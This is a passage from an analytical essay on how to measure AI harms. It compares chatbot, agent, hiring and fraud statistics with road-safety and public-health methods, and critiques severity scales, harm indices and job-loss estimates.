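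Larger safety improvements take fewer miles to demonstrate, but the formula behind the 11 billion figure fails for them. For a fleet that is 80% safer, it gives about 177 million miles, which can't be right because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million. The formula relies on the bell curve, which describes small counts badly. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) makes this objection to several such estimates and proposes a method designed for zero to ten fatal crashes.

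In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers objects that the calculation considers only the miles. Developers design and test a car for safety before putting it on the road, so the miles should add to that evidence rather than have to prove safety on their own. This is reasonable, but confidence in the car then depends partly on the developer's own testing, which a regulator would need to see. The miles also become weaker evidence whenever the software changes, and Waymo's total combines many versions. AI companies replace their chatbots' models often enough to have the same problem.

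### Koopman's case against a single death rate

Some people think the existing evidence is good enough. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a neurosurgeon who compares self-driving cars to a drug that works so well that doctors stop the trial early and give it to everyone. The engineer Philip Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, thinks such arguments put too much weight on net harm. He says no company has driven enough miles to support a credible conclusion about deaths, and that a lower death rate wouldn't be sufficient anyway.

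Koopman imagines that every car in America becomes self-driving overnight and annual road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children in marked school crossings, hit by speeding cars that have just run a red light. Almost nobody would accept this result, despite the much lower net death rate. He calls such patterns risk hot spots, and is particularly concerned about harm moving from people inside cars to pedestrians and cyclists.

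There is little data on whether this is happening. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 86% fewer with cyclists. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on three crashes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high.

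Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, add that comparing overall rates with those of human drivers can make self-driving software look better than it is. A new car with automatic emergency braking may be safer than the average car on the road even if its self-driving system is worse than a person driving the same new car, because the braking system makes up for the bad driving.

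They also question whether a fleet's past safety predicts its future safety. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but every car in a fleet runs the same software, so one faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it. Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic treats each mile as a separate trial, but a fleet could complete 272 million miles without a death and then have ten in a weekend. The concern is even stronger for a chatbot, since a company can change the model for hundreds of millions of people at once.

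Koopman would keep the comparison with human drivers but make it one of several requirements. A fleet would also have to obey traffic laws, avoid crashes that a careful driver could avoid, and not increase the danger to any identifiable group, and a good score on one requirement couldn't make up for failing another. This is a convincing argument against using one number to decide whether a fleet may operate. But each additional requirement applies to a smaller set of events, so it takes more miles to judge. If a fleet hasn't driven enough miles to judge deaths overall, it has even less evidence about deaths of children in crossings.

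He would also rather judge the transport system by deaths per person than by deaths per mile, since cheap robotaxis could lead people to travel more. Waymo replies that its cars would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cancel out their benefit. That figure understates Waymo's case. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, people who switched from driving would have to travel more than five times as far to have as many injury crashes as before. This calculation doesn't apply to people who switched from trains, because trains are already safer than cars.

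### Users, messages, tasks and hours

A mile is a fairly good unit for comparing driving harms because one mile of city driving is much like another. Chatbots have no equivalent unit. Their harms could be divided by users, conversations, messages or hours, and the choice can change which of two systems has the higher rate of harm.

In a hypothetical example, an office assistant has a million weekly users, who each have two short conversations a week. A companion app has 100,000 users, who each have 20 long conversations a week. In one week, the assistant gives 100 dangerous responses and the companion gives 50.

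| | Office assistant | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Conversations | 2 million | 2 million |
| Messages | 10 million | 100 million |
| Hours of use | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Dangerous responses | 100 | 50 |
| Per million users | **100** | 500 |
| Per million conversations | 50 | **25** |
| Per million messages | 10 | **0.5** |
| Per million hours | 1,000 | **50** |

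The lower rate in each row is in bold. The companion app's harm rate is five times as high per user but one-twentieth as high per message. A parent deciding whether to let a child use the app would want the rate per user, which includes the risk from heavy use. An engineer comparing two versions of a model might prefer the rate per message or per conversation, because it doesn't depend on how popular the product is.

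Companies can also influence some of these denominators. A chatbot that ended every reply with a question would probably draw out more messages, and its harm rate per message could fall without anyone being safer. Critics of the per-mile death rate make the same objection about driving. Messages are also less interchangeable than miles. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so the two-hundredth message may carry more risk than the second. An average over all messages would hide that difference.

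The task is the natural unit for agents, but tasks range from renaming a file to rebuilding a company's database. Suppose one agent completes 10,000 six-minute tasks and another completes 1,000 ten-hour tasks, and each deletes somebody's data five times. The second agent's failure rate is ten times higher per task and ten times lower per hour. Dividing by hours also makes faster agents look worse. If two agents do identical work and make identical mistakes, but one finishes in half the time, its failure rate per hour is twice as high.

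A regulator could require companies to report several of these rates, since they presumably have most of the numbers in their logs. The regulator would still have to define "conversation", because companies might differ on whether a user who returns to the same chat window the next morning has started a new one.

### OpenAI's percentages

The best-known rates that any chatbot company has published come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In October 2025 the company estimated how often three kinds of distress appeared in a given week:

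| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Suicidal planning and emotional attachment are equally common per user, but not per message. Part of the difference may come from the definitions, because the share of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

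ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that 0.07% of them was about 560,000 people and 0.15% was 1.2 million. The same shares of ChatGPT's current 1.2 billion users would be 840,000 and 1.8 million, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the shares have changed. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 would probably count many people more than once. The categories also overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

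These percentages are closer to a measure of exposure than a rate of harm, since they describe the occasions when a bad response could do the most damage. Somebody who tells ChatGPT about a plan to die may have had the plan for months, and the conversation may help. Calculating a rate of harm would also require the number of bad responses.

OpenAI reports only relative changes in how often its models' responses fall short of its standards in ordinary use. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced such responses by 65% in conversations about suicide and about severe mental illness, and by about 80% in conversations showing emotional reliance. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI does give absolute scores on its own tests, where the updated model met the company's standards 91% of the time in difficult conversations about suicide, compared with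 77% for the earlier version. But OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to fail them, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing the signs of each kind of distress and what good and bad responses look like. Outside mental health experts reviewed its definitions. The company then used a detection system to find real conversations that matched. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the wider project, and some of them rated responses. These raters agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable, so people could still dispute the numerator even if the detection system were perfect.

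Rare events are especially hard to detect, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose that 1,500 of a million users really show signs of suicidal planning, and the system catches 1,350 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, it adds almost 1,000 people, and the measured share is 0.23% instead of the true 0.15%. If it wrongly flags two in every thousand, the measured share rises to 0.33%, although the users are the same. These error rates are invented, because OpenAI published none with its estimates. It said only that it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the true cases.

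Outsiders can't reproduce OpenAI's figures because the conversations are private and the company hasn't published its detection system or full taxonomies. OpenAI also cautions that its methods will change and that later figures may not be comparable, so a fall from 0.15% to 0.10% might reflect happier users, a stricter definition or a better detector. Nobody could compare these figures with ones from Google or Character.AI unless those companies adopted the same definitions.

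Waymo also reports on its own product, but it publishes its mileage and a list of crashes that researchers can match to NHTSA's records, which helped IIHS check Waymo's claims. OpenAI could come closer to this without exposing anyone's chats. It could publish its definitions, its detector's error rates and its total numbers of users and messages, and let an independent auditor reclassify a random sample of conversations.

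### Making do with rough denominators

A less demanding approach is to ask whether a problem is growing or shrinking. The AI Incident Database, the research group MIT FutureTech and the nonprofit Arcadia Impact are working on a project that sorts types of incident into phases. Santoro, who advises the project, describes a range from rare occurrence through rapid expansion to endemic patterns. In epidemiology, an endemic disease is one that is always present in a population. The project assigns a phase by estimating factors such as the rate of harm and the scale of deployment. Mengesha and colleagues classify problems as escalating or receding in a similar way.

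Phases could help a regulator even when the estimates are rough. If a type of incident is rare, investigators can examine every case. If it is expanding quickly, waiting for better data may be a mistake. Once it is endemic, investigators learn less from each case, and a regular survey is probably a better use of money.

However, a sufficiently inaccurate denominator can put an incident type in the wrong phase. Suppose reports of fraud using cloned voices triple in a year, and the best estimates of growth in the use of voice cloning range from twofold to fivefold. Reported fraud per use rose by 50% if use doubled, but fell by 40% if use grew fivefold. Both calculations assume victims reported the same share of frauds in each year. Companies that sell voice-cloning software could narrow the range considerably by publishing how many voices their customers clone.

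## How can a death, a fraud and a wrongful arrest be put on one scale?

A rate of harm is only useful if the harms in it are comparable. Road deaths are comparable with each other, but the harms AI systems have contributed to are as different as suicides, scams and wrongful arrests. If each counted as one incident, 1,000 small frauds would outweigh 100 deaths. A regulator who wants a single figure has to decide how much each kind of harm should count.

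### How crash data grade injuries

American police grade everyone involved in a crash on a five-letter scale called KABCO. K means killed, A a suspected serious injury, B a suspected minor injury, C a possible injury and O no apparent injury. The officer usually has no medical training and judges by what they can see at the roadside.

Medical researchers use the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable). Trained coders assign the grades from hospital records, and a patient's overall grade is usually the grade of their worst injury.

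Police and medical injury grades often disagree. When the US Department of Transportation estimates the cost of crashes, it converts police grades into medical ones using a table that puts more than half of the people with a police grade of A at level 1, minor. A scalp wound can bleed alarmingly and heal in a week, and a dangerous internal injury may not be visible.

Deaths are much easier to grade than injuries because people seldom disagree about them, and analysts can correct the record if an injured person dies a week later. Injuries far outnumber deaths, so they would make a less erratic statistic, but only if people graded them consistently.

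### Tiers and types of AI harm

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sorts harm that has already happened into three tiers. The lowest is the ordinary AI incident. A serious incident involves a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources.

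A death is always at least a serious incident. Fraud counts as harm to property and a wrongful arrest as a violation of rights, but Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to define when these are serious. Two countries could therefore report different numbers of serious incidents after identical events. The tiers are also very broad, since one death and 50 deaths can both be classed as a serious incident.

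*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, instead divides harms into tangible and intangible ones. Tangible harms are "observable, verifiable, and definitive", while intangible harms can't be directly observed or have no material or physical effect. Death and stolen money are tangible. A wrongful arrest involves both kinds, because the police record the hours in a cell but the violation of the person's rights is intangible. This distinction helps predict which counts will be reliable, but it doesn't rank harms by severity.

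The severity ratings in MIT's incident tracker build on CSET's categories. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the scale, which covers ten kinds of harm: bodily harm, lost money, property damage, infrastructure damage, environmental damage, malicious or toxic content, unequal treatment, violations of human or civil rights, threats to democratic norms, and invasions of privacy.

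A language model first summarises an incident and lists its harms. It then rates their severity in a separate step, without the commentary from the original news reports, because Mylius found that the commentary led to errors. Spot checks suggested that the model's rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents.

The ratings run from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), with some zeros where the model recorded nothing. Each kind of harm gets separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the model infers from the description. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses a June 2026 export of 1,498 incidents with 30 ratings each, or 44,940 in total. Most ratings are low. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a 1 and only ten have a 5.

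MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* has added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation, bringing its total to 13 kinds of harm.

### Why the ratings can't be added

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to judge 24 AI risks on a five-level scale adapted from the CSET and MIT work. These are some of its thresholds:

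| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

Severity levels rank incidents but don't measure how much worse one level is than another, so adding or averaging them can rank products wrongly. Suppose one product causes two substantial incidents and another causes one severe incident and one negligible one. The first product has the higher total, 6 points to 5, and the higher average, even though it may have killed two people and the second 900,000.

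Crash researchers have estimated those distances. For cost-benefit analysis, the Department of Transportation counts a minor injury (level 1) as 0.3% of a death, a serious one (level 3) as 10.5% and a critical one (level 5) as 59.3%. Level 3 is therefore 35 times as bad as level 1, not three times. Trauma doctors do combine grades. Their Injury Severity Score adds the squares of the grades for a patient's three worst-injured body regions. They can justify this formula because it helps predict which patients will die. Nobody has a similar test for a formula that combines privacy violations with financial losses.

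Comparing across the columns is harder still. "Severe" starts at 100 deaths in one column and a loss of $100 million in another, or $1 million per death. "Catastrophic" starts at a million deaths and $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. Taken literally, a life would be worth a tenth as much at the catastrophic threshold as at the severe one. Saeri and colleagues warn that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and Mylius doesn't claim that they are in the original scale.

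The survey's main result is that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. But some of them may have been imagining a million deaths and others a $100 billion loss.

MIT offers the option of sorting incidents by their highest rating for any kind of harm, which avoids adding ratings together. But this treats a 4 for privacy as equal to a 4 for physical harm, and ranks an incident with one 4 the same as an incident with ten.

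### AI Harmonics

Two recent proposals try to turn ranked data into an index without assigning a number to each harm. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) started with 816 expert annotations of incidents from the AIAAIC Repository. Each annotation recorded a kind of harm and a group of people who suffered it.

The researchers ranked nine groups by how severe they considered harm to each. Artists and content creators ranked lowest, at 1, and the general public highest, at 9. Workers were at 5 and vulnerable groups at 7. For each kind of harm, the researchers calculated the share of annotations involving each group. They then added up the shares from the lowest-ranked group to the highest, and drew a curve with the running total on the horizontal axis and the group's rank divided by nine on the vertical axis. The index is the area under the curve, and a higher figure is supposed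 to mean a more urgent problem.

The geometry hides a simple calculation. The area always equals

(average rank − 0.5) ÷ 9

If half of the annotations for a harm involved users (rank 6) and half involved vulnerable groups (rank 7), the average rank would be 6.5 and the index 0.67.

Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85. Physical and psychological harm each scored 0.73, and financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51. Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms need urgent attention.

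However, the ranking is based on who suffered, not how badly, so a trivial annoyance to the general public raises the index more than the death of an artist. The method also averages the ranks, which gives every step between them the same weight. Ranked data don't support that calculation, although Vei and colleagues present the method as free of assumptions about the distance between ranks.

Vei and colleagues tested whether the results depended on their ranking of the groups. Swapping neighbouring groups up to five times barely changed the order of the harms. But people could disagree about the ranking by much more than that. Reversing it completely would turn each score into one minus itself, so financial harm would come first at 0.49 and political harm last at 0.15. They calculate that the score for physical harm could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86, depending on how the groups are ranked.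 They describe their ranking as illustrative and invite users to supply another, so the index can't be used to settle which group's suffering should count for more.

### Lorenz zonoids

The second proposal, by Giudici and colleagues, uses ideas from the study of income inequality. To draw a Lorenz curve, economists rank people from poorest to richest and plot the share of all income that goes to the poorest 10%, the poorest 20% and so on. The Gini index summarizes the curve in one number, which is zero when everyone has the same income. A Lorenz zonoid extends the curve to several quantities at once.

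For each of MIT's ten kinds of harm, the researchers counted incidents in a table with five rows, for severity levels 1 to 5, and three columns, for direct, indirect and inferred harm. For each of the 32 possible combinations of rows, they calculated the share of the rows it contained and the share of each column's incidents it contained. These four shares are the coordinates of a point, and the zonoid is the smallest solid without dents that contains all 32 points.

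To get a single number, they divided each column by its average and measured the distance between each pair of rows. The index is zero if the incidents are spread evenly over the five levels and rises as they bunch together. Environmental damage scored highest, at 0.461, followed by damage to infrastructure at 0.459 and to property at 0.450. Malicious content scored lowest, at 0.359.

Environmental damage came first because almost none of the incidents caused any. Nearly every incident has a 1 for it, and an earlier page of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* mentions only one with a higher direct rating. If every incident had the same rating in all three columns, the formula would give 0.462, whether that rating was negligible or catastrophic.

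Giudici and colleagues also applied the AI Harmonics formula to MIT's direct severity ratings, which avoids having to rank victims. Malicious content came first, with a score equivalent to an average rating of 1.65, and environmental damage came last, at 1.00. A second zonoid index, based on volume, ranked the ten harms in exactly the opposite order.

They caution that high zonoid values "do not by themselves indicate greater absolute severity", but suggest that these harms may deserve a closer look. A regulator who followed that suggestion would start with the kind of harm that AI incidents rarely cause. The index could help a statistician study how ratings are distributed, but it is of little use for setting priorities.

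### Healthy years and dollars

Public health and transport officials have compared unlike harms for decades, and they do it by choosing weights openly. In public health, the usual unit is the disability-adjusted life year, which is one lost year of healthy life:

healthy years lost = years lost to early death + (years of illness × disability weight)

The weight runs from 0 for perfect health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Researchers derive the weights largely from surveys in which people judge which of two conditions is worse. The Global Burden of Disease study gives moderate anxiety a weight of 0.133, so three months of it counts as losing about 0.03 of a healthy year.

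Transport officials use money as the common scale. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. It prices small reductions in risk, not the life of any particular person. The Department of Transportation has recently used a value of a little over $13 million.

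The choice between these units matters even when comparing deaths. The suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer counts for about six times as much in healthy years lost as the death of the 76-year-old man who fell while hurrying to meet a chatbot, because Setzer could have expected to live more than 60 more years. The two deaths count equally when measured in the Department of Transportation's dollars.

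### An invented comparison

Suppose that in one year a companion app contributes to the death of a 40-year-old who would otherwise have lived another 40 years. Voice-cloning software enables 1,000 frauds, with an average loss of $20,000. Face-recognition software leads police to arrest an innocent man and hold him for 30 hours. One in ten fraud victims has moderate anxiety for three months, and the arrested man has it for six.

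The arrest also needs a dollar value. We could use the $300,000 that Detroit paid Robert Williams in 2024 after police wrongly arrested him based on a face-recognition match. Finally, a hypothetical panel of citizens might give a death 100 points, a wrongful arrest 50 and a fraud 0.01.

| Weights | Death | 1,000 frauds | Wrongful arrest | Order, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy years lost | 40 | 3.3 | 0.07 | Death, frauds, arrest |
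| Dollars | 13 million | 20 million | 0.3 million | Frauds, death, arrest |
| Panel's points | 100 | 10 | 50 | Death, arrest, frauds |

Each set of weights ranks the same events in a different order. Smaller choices matter too. In dollars, the death would outrank the frauds if the average loss fell below $13,000. Some economists would count the frauds as far less than $20 million, since the thieves still have the money. On Saeri and colleagues' thresholds, the death and the frauds would both be "substantial", so the scale couldn't rank one above the other.

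### Harms with no agreed unit

Neither healthy years nor dollars works well for the arrest. Healthy years measure the man's anxiety but not the injustice, so his arrest would count for nothing if it had not distressed him. The dollar figure comes from a settlement, which depends on the lawyers and on what the city feared from a trial. Another possible rate comes from federal law, which allows up to $50,000 in compensation for each year a wrongly convicted federal prisoner spends in prison. At that rate, 30 hours would be worth $171, less than a thousandth of what Detroit paid.

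Discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to elections raise the same difficulty. If a lender's software wrongly rejects 100 applicants, the financial loss may be the same whether it rejected them at random or because of their race, but most people would think rejecting them because of their race is much worse.

The existing severity scales have gaps here too. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) used ten cases to test a set of rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. It found that definitions were especially lacking for large-scale manipulation and psychological harm. The cases included psychological harm to chatbot users and the mass production of sexual images of real people with the chatbot Grok, which reached about 6,700 images an hour.

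Both cases reached level 3 for several kinds of harm but level 4 for none, although regulators had treated them as severe. The scale had no rule for combining several 3s, and its level descriptions didn't cover emotional dependence or loss of dignity. MIT's new category for psychological harm fills part of this gap. Gomez and colleagues would also adjust severity for the victim's vulnerability, because a chatbot that encourages delusions is more dangerous to someone who already has psychosis.

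Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible, is hard to score for another reason. It may not have hurt anybody when it begins. Gomez and colleagues' rules therefore call for immediate escalation if a developer loses control of a system, whatever the harm so far. That suits an alarm, but a casualty statistic would still record zero until someone is hurt.

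### An index or a table

The best argument for a single index is that regulators can't avoid weighing harms against one another. An agency with ten investigators has to decide how many to assign to companion apps and how many to voice cloning, and its decision implies a view of how a suicide compares with a fraud. An index would make that view public, so people could argue with it. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that severity levels already involve value judgements, even when nobody states them.

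A total can hide what happened. Suppose that in the year after the invented example, there are two deaths and only 300 frauds. The harm from those two products falls from $33 million to $32 million, so the index improves even though twice as many people have died. An index also tends to treat unmeasured harms as zero.

A table of separate counts, with rows for deaths, serious injuries, money lost and wrongful arrests, would show the extra death. It could also mark psychological harm as "not measured", whereas a single total could omit it without readers noticing. If one product had a lower rate than another in every row, a regulator could call it safer without choosing any weights. Readers could calculate an index from the table but could not work out the number of deaths from an index alone.

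The OECD's proposed form for reporting AI incidents doesn't require the numbers such a table needs. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items, of which seven are mandatory. The mandatory items include the severity tier and type of harm, but the numbers of deaths and injuries and the size of any financial loss are optional. Perset and colleagues wanted to keep reporting simple, and a person filing a report may not know the numbers. But unlike a severity tier, a count of deaths would remain useful if a country changed its definition of "serious".

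Road safety officials use both counts and weights, but at different stages. NHTSA publishes the number of deaths without putting a price on them, then applies dollar values when it compares the costs and benefits of a proposed rule. If the Department of Transportation raises the value of a statistical life, some rules that had looked too expensive become worthwhile, but the death count does not change.

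## How can harm spread thinly over many people be measured?

A table of harms can only include harms that somebody has recorded. Diffuse harm affects many people, each so slightly or untraceably that there is no single event to record. Software that screens job applicants can cause this kind of harm.

### A small bias against 100,000 applicants

Suppose several employers use the same program to choose whom to interview, and 100,000 people over 50 apply to them in a year. With fair screening, 10% of these applicants would get an interview. The program is slightly biased against older people, so only 9% do. Older applicants lose 1,000 interviews because of the bias, and if one interview in five leads to a job, they lose 200 jobs.

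No applicant can show that they lost one of those interviews. The program rejected 91,000 older people, and fair screening would have rejected 90,000, so the chance that the bias caused any particular rejection is about 1.1%. Employers may not notice the bias either. An employer with 100 older applicants would interview nine of them instead of ten, and chance alone commonly moves that number by three.

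Sidhu and colleagues warn that the companies that build and use AI systems may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, which leaves detection to the people affected. But a rejected applicant has no way of knowing that the program was biased. If a lawsuit eventually exposed the bias, the AI Incident Database would probably record all the rejections under one incident number.

An auditor could test for the bias by sending employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's age. The auditor would need about 13,500 applications for each age to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 10% to 9%. An auditor with access to the program could instead run the same real applications through it twice, changing only the dates that reveal the applicant's age.

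To turn the bias into a total, the auditor would also need to know how many people the program screened. Santoro finds that this denominator is missing for hiring software. A bias of one percentage point means 10,000 lost interviews among a million applicants and 200,000 among 20 million.

The 200 jobs still exist, and younger applicants presumably got them. The total therefore measures how much the program transferred from one group to another, and a statistic that subtracted gains from losses would show no harm.

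### How air pollution gets a death toll

Death certificates almost never mention air pollution. Doctors record the heart attack, stroke or lung disease that killed the patient, and all of these also kill people who breathe clean air. Yet WHO estimates that outdoor air pollution caused 4.2 million early deaths in 2019.

Researchers calculate such tolls from people's exposure and a dose-response relation, which is how much the death rate rises as the dose increases. The best-known early measurement came from Harvard's Six Cities study, published in 1993. The researchers followed 8,111 American adults for 14 to 16 years. After they adjusted for smoking and other risks, the death rate was 26% higher in the city with the dirtiest air than in the one with the cleanest. A later study of about 500,000 Americans found that the death rate rose by roughly 6% for every additional 10 micrograms of fine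 particles per cubic metre of air.

In a hypothetical city, 10,000 adults die each year and the air contains 10 micrograms more pollution than a cleaner level. The relative risk is 1.06, so the attributable fraction is 0.06 ÷ 1.06, or 5.7%. The extra pollution therefore accounts for about 570 of the 10,000 deaths, although nobody can identify which ones.

The same method would need four things for AI:

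| | Fine particles | Biased hiring software | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Monitors and satellites measure it | Sellers know the number of applicants but don't publish it | Companies have logs, but there is no agreed unit of dose |
| Dose-response relation | Long studies of large populations | Auditors can test it with matched applications | Largely unknown |
| Usual rate of the harm | Death registers | Employers' interview rates | Known for suicide, not for false beliefs |
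| Comparison | Cleaner air | The same applicants, screened fairly | No chatbot, a safer one, or whatever people would use instead |

Among AI systems, hiring software does harm that can be measured most like that of air pollution. Applicants don't choose which employers screen them with a biased program, and an auditor can measure the effect in days. Harm from chatbots is much harder to measure. Soot does much the same damage from one decade to the next, but a 16-year study of chatbot users would produce a precise estimate for a model that had gone out of use long before the study ended.

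### Two measures of lost jobs

Some economists who study AI and employment count events, and others compare employment in jobs that AI can do with employment in jobs that it can't.

The investment bank Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that the count includes only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI. It leaves out jobs that companies never advertised and teams that shrank as people left. In June, Goldman's model put AI's net drag on employment at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries, more than twice the monthly average of the layoff count.

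Companies' explanations aren't reliable either. Fortune (2025) described 14,000 job cuts at Amazon as AI-linked, although the company's chief executive had said they were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". A company may prefer to tell investors about efficiency rather than weak sales. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which keeps a similar tally, found that employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. AI's effect on jobs is unlikely to have fallen by 97% in five months, so much of the change probably reflects what companies chose to announce and how they explained it.

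An incident database is even less suited to counting lost jobs. OECD's *Goldman Sachs Plans Layoffs Citing AI-Driven Efficiency* (2025) treats job loss as a form of harm but records the bank's job cuts as a single event.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million American workers rather than companies' statements. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if their employment had grown as fast as in the other groups. Older workers show no comparable gap, and the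 researchers find no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring. The chance of leaving or losing a job fell at least as much for young workers in the most exposed jobs as for other young workers. A layoff count could therefore be right and still miss nearly all of the 19% gap. The gap figure could also be right, but it covers only young workers, so it would miss a 45-year-old whom a company openly replaced with AI.

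A relative fall in exposed employment doesn't measure how many jobs AI has destroyed, because workers may have moved to other jobs. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and five move from the exposed jobs to the others. Everyone still has a job, but exposed employment is now 95 against 105, a shortfall of nearly 10%. Something like this may have happened on a larger scale, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll data fell by only 1.9%.

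### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured what AI caused. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version that reported a 16% decline, call the AI explanation flawed. One alternative explanation is that interest rates, which began rising months before ChatGPT appeared, hit the same occupations. Controlling for interest rates barely changes the Stanford result, although the available measure of each occupation's sensitivity to rates relies on older data and may fit office work poorly.

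Adjusting for education makes a bigger difference. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth, but accounting for the share of workers with a degree halves that gap to 9 points. It isn't clear that the researchers should do this, since AI may do the most harm to workers who rely on the kind of knowledge universities teach. If so, the adjustment removes part of the effect they are trying to measure.

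The exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic. Their relative position rose by about 13 points to a peak in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The reversal of the boom accounts for about 13 points of that fall, leaving about 17 to be explained.

The most serious doubt concerns the payroll data, which include too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole country. From 2022 to 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a national census survey, whose margin of error included zero. The results are close for professional, information and financial services and differ mostly for education, health and public administration. Changes to the survey's respondent weights may account for some of the discrepancy.

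Other researchers have also found little effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a Danish study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, is one example. In December 2025, a Goldman economist still saw no relationship between AI exposure and employment across the economy, according to Fortune (2025). But SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, mentions several studies that found reduced hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain. Goldman's latest note reports that industries with more AI adoption have higher unemployment and, outside manufacturing, weaker employment growth.

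AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs, but the evidence doesn't support a single national figure. A regulator could still learn from tracking the gap, which widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026 by the same measure.

### What fraud victims tell the FBI

The United States already has an official count of AI-related fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints with some reference to AI, with losses of $893 million. These complaints made up about 2% of all those sent to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025 and 4% of the losses. Fraudulent investments accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and fake business emails for $30 million.

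According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the AI figures cover schemes in which the complaint refers to AI, so the label depends on what the victim writes. A woman who wires money after hearing an AI copy of her grandson's voice won't appear in the figures if she still believes it was him or thinks the caller was a good mimic. The figures may also include scams that sell a fake AI trading program, even if the criminals used no AI.

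Victims reported losing $8.6 billion to investment fraud in total. The FBI treats the difference between this and the $632 million as evidence that many victims don't realise AI was involved. Some surely don't, but the same difference would appear if most fraudsters hadn't used AI. The FBI didn't collect the label in 2023 or 2024, so we can't examine a trend yet.

Many victims never complain. Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, cites research that only 14% of financial fraud victims report it to the authorities, so it multiplies the losses reported to the FBI by 7.1. The resulting estimate for AI-enabled fraud in *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) is $6.3 billion. The press release says AI fraud "added another" $6.3 billion, but the FBI's overall total already includes AI complaints, so adding the two figures would count the same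 losses twice.

Using the multiplier means assuming that victims who stay silent lose as much on average as those who complain. People who lose their savings are probably more likely to contact the FBI than people who lose $50. If silent victims lost a tenth as much on average, the AI total would be about $1.4 billion. Neither estimate corrects for victims who report a fraud without knowing that AI was involved.

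### Reports of abuse imagery

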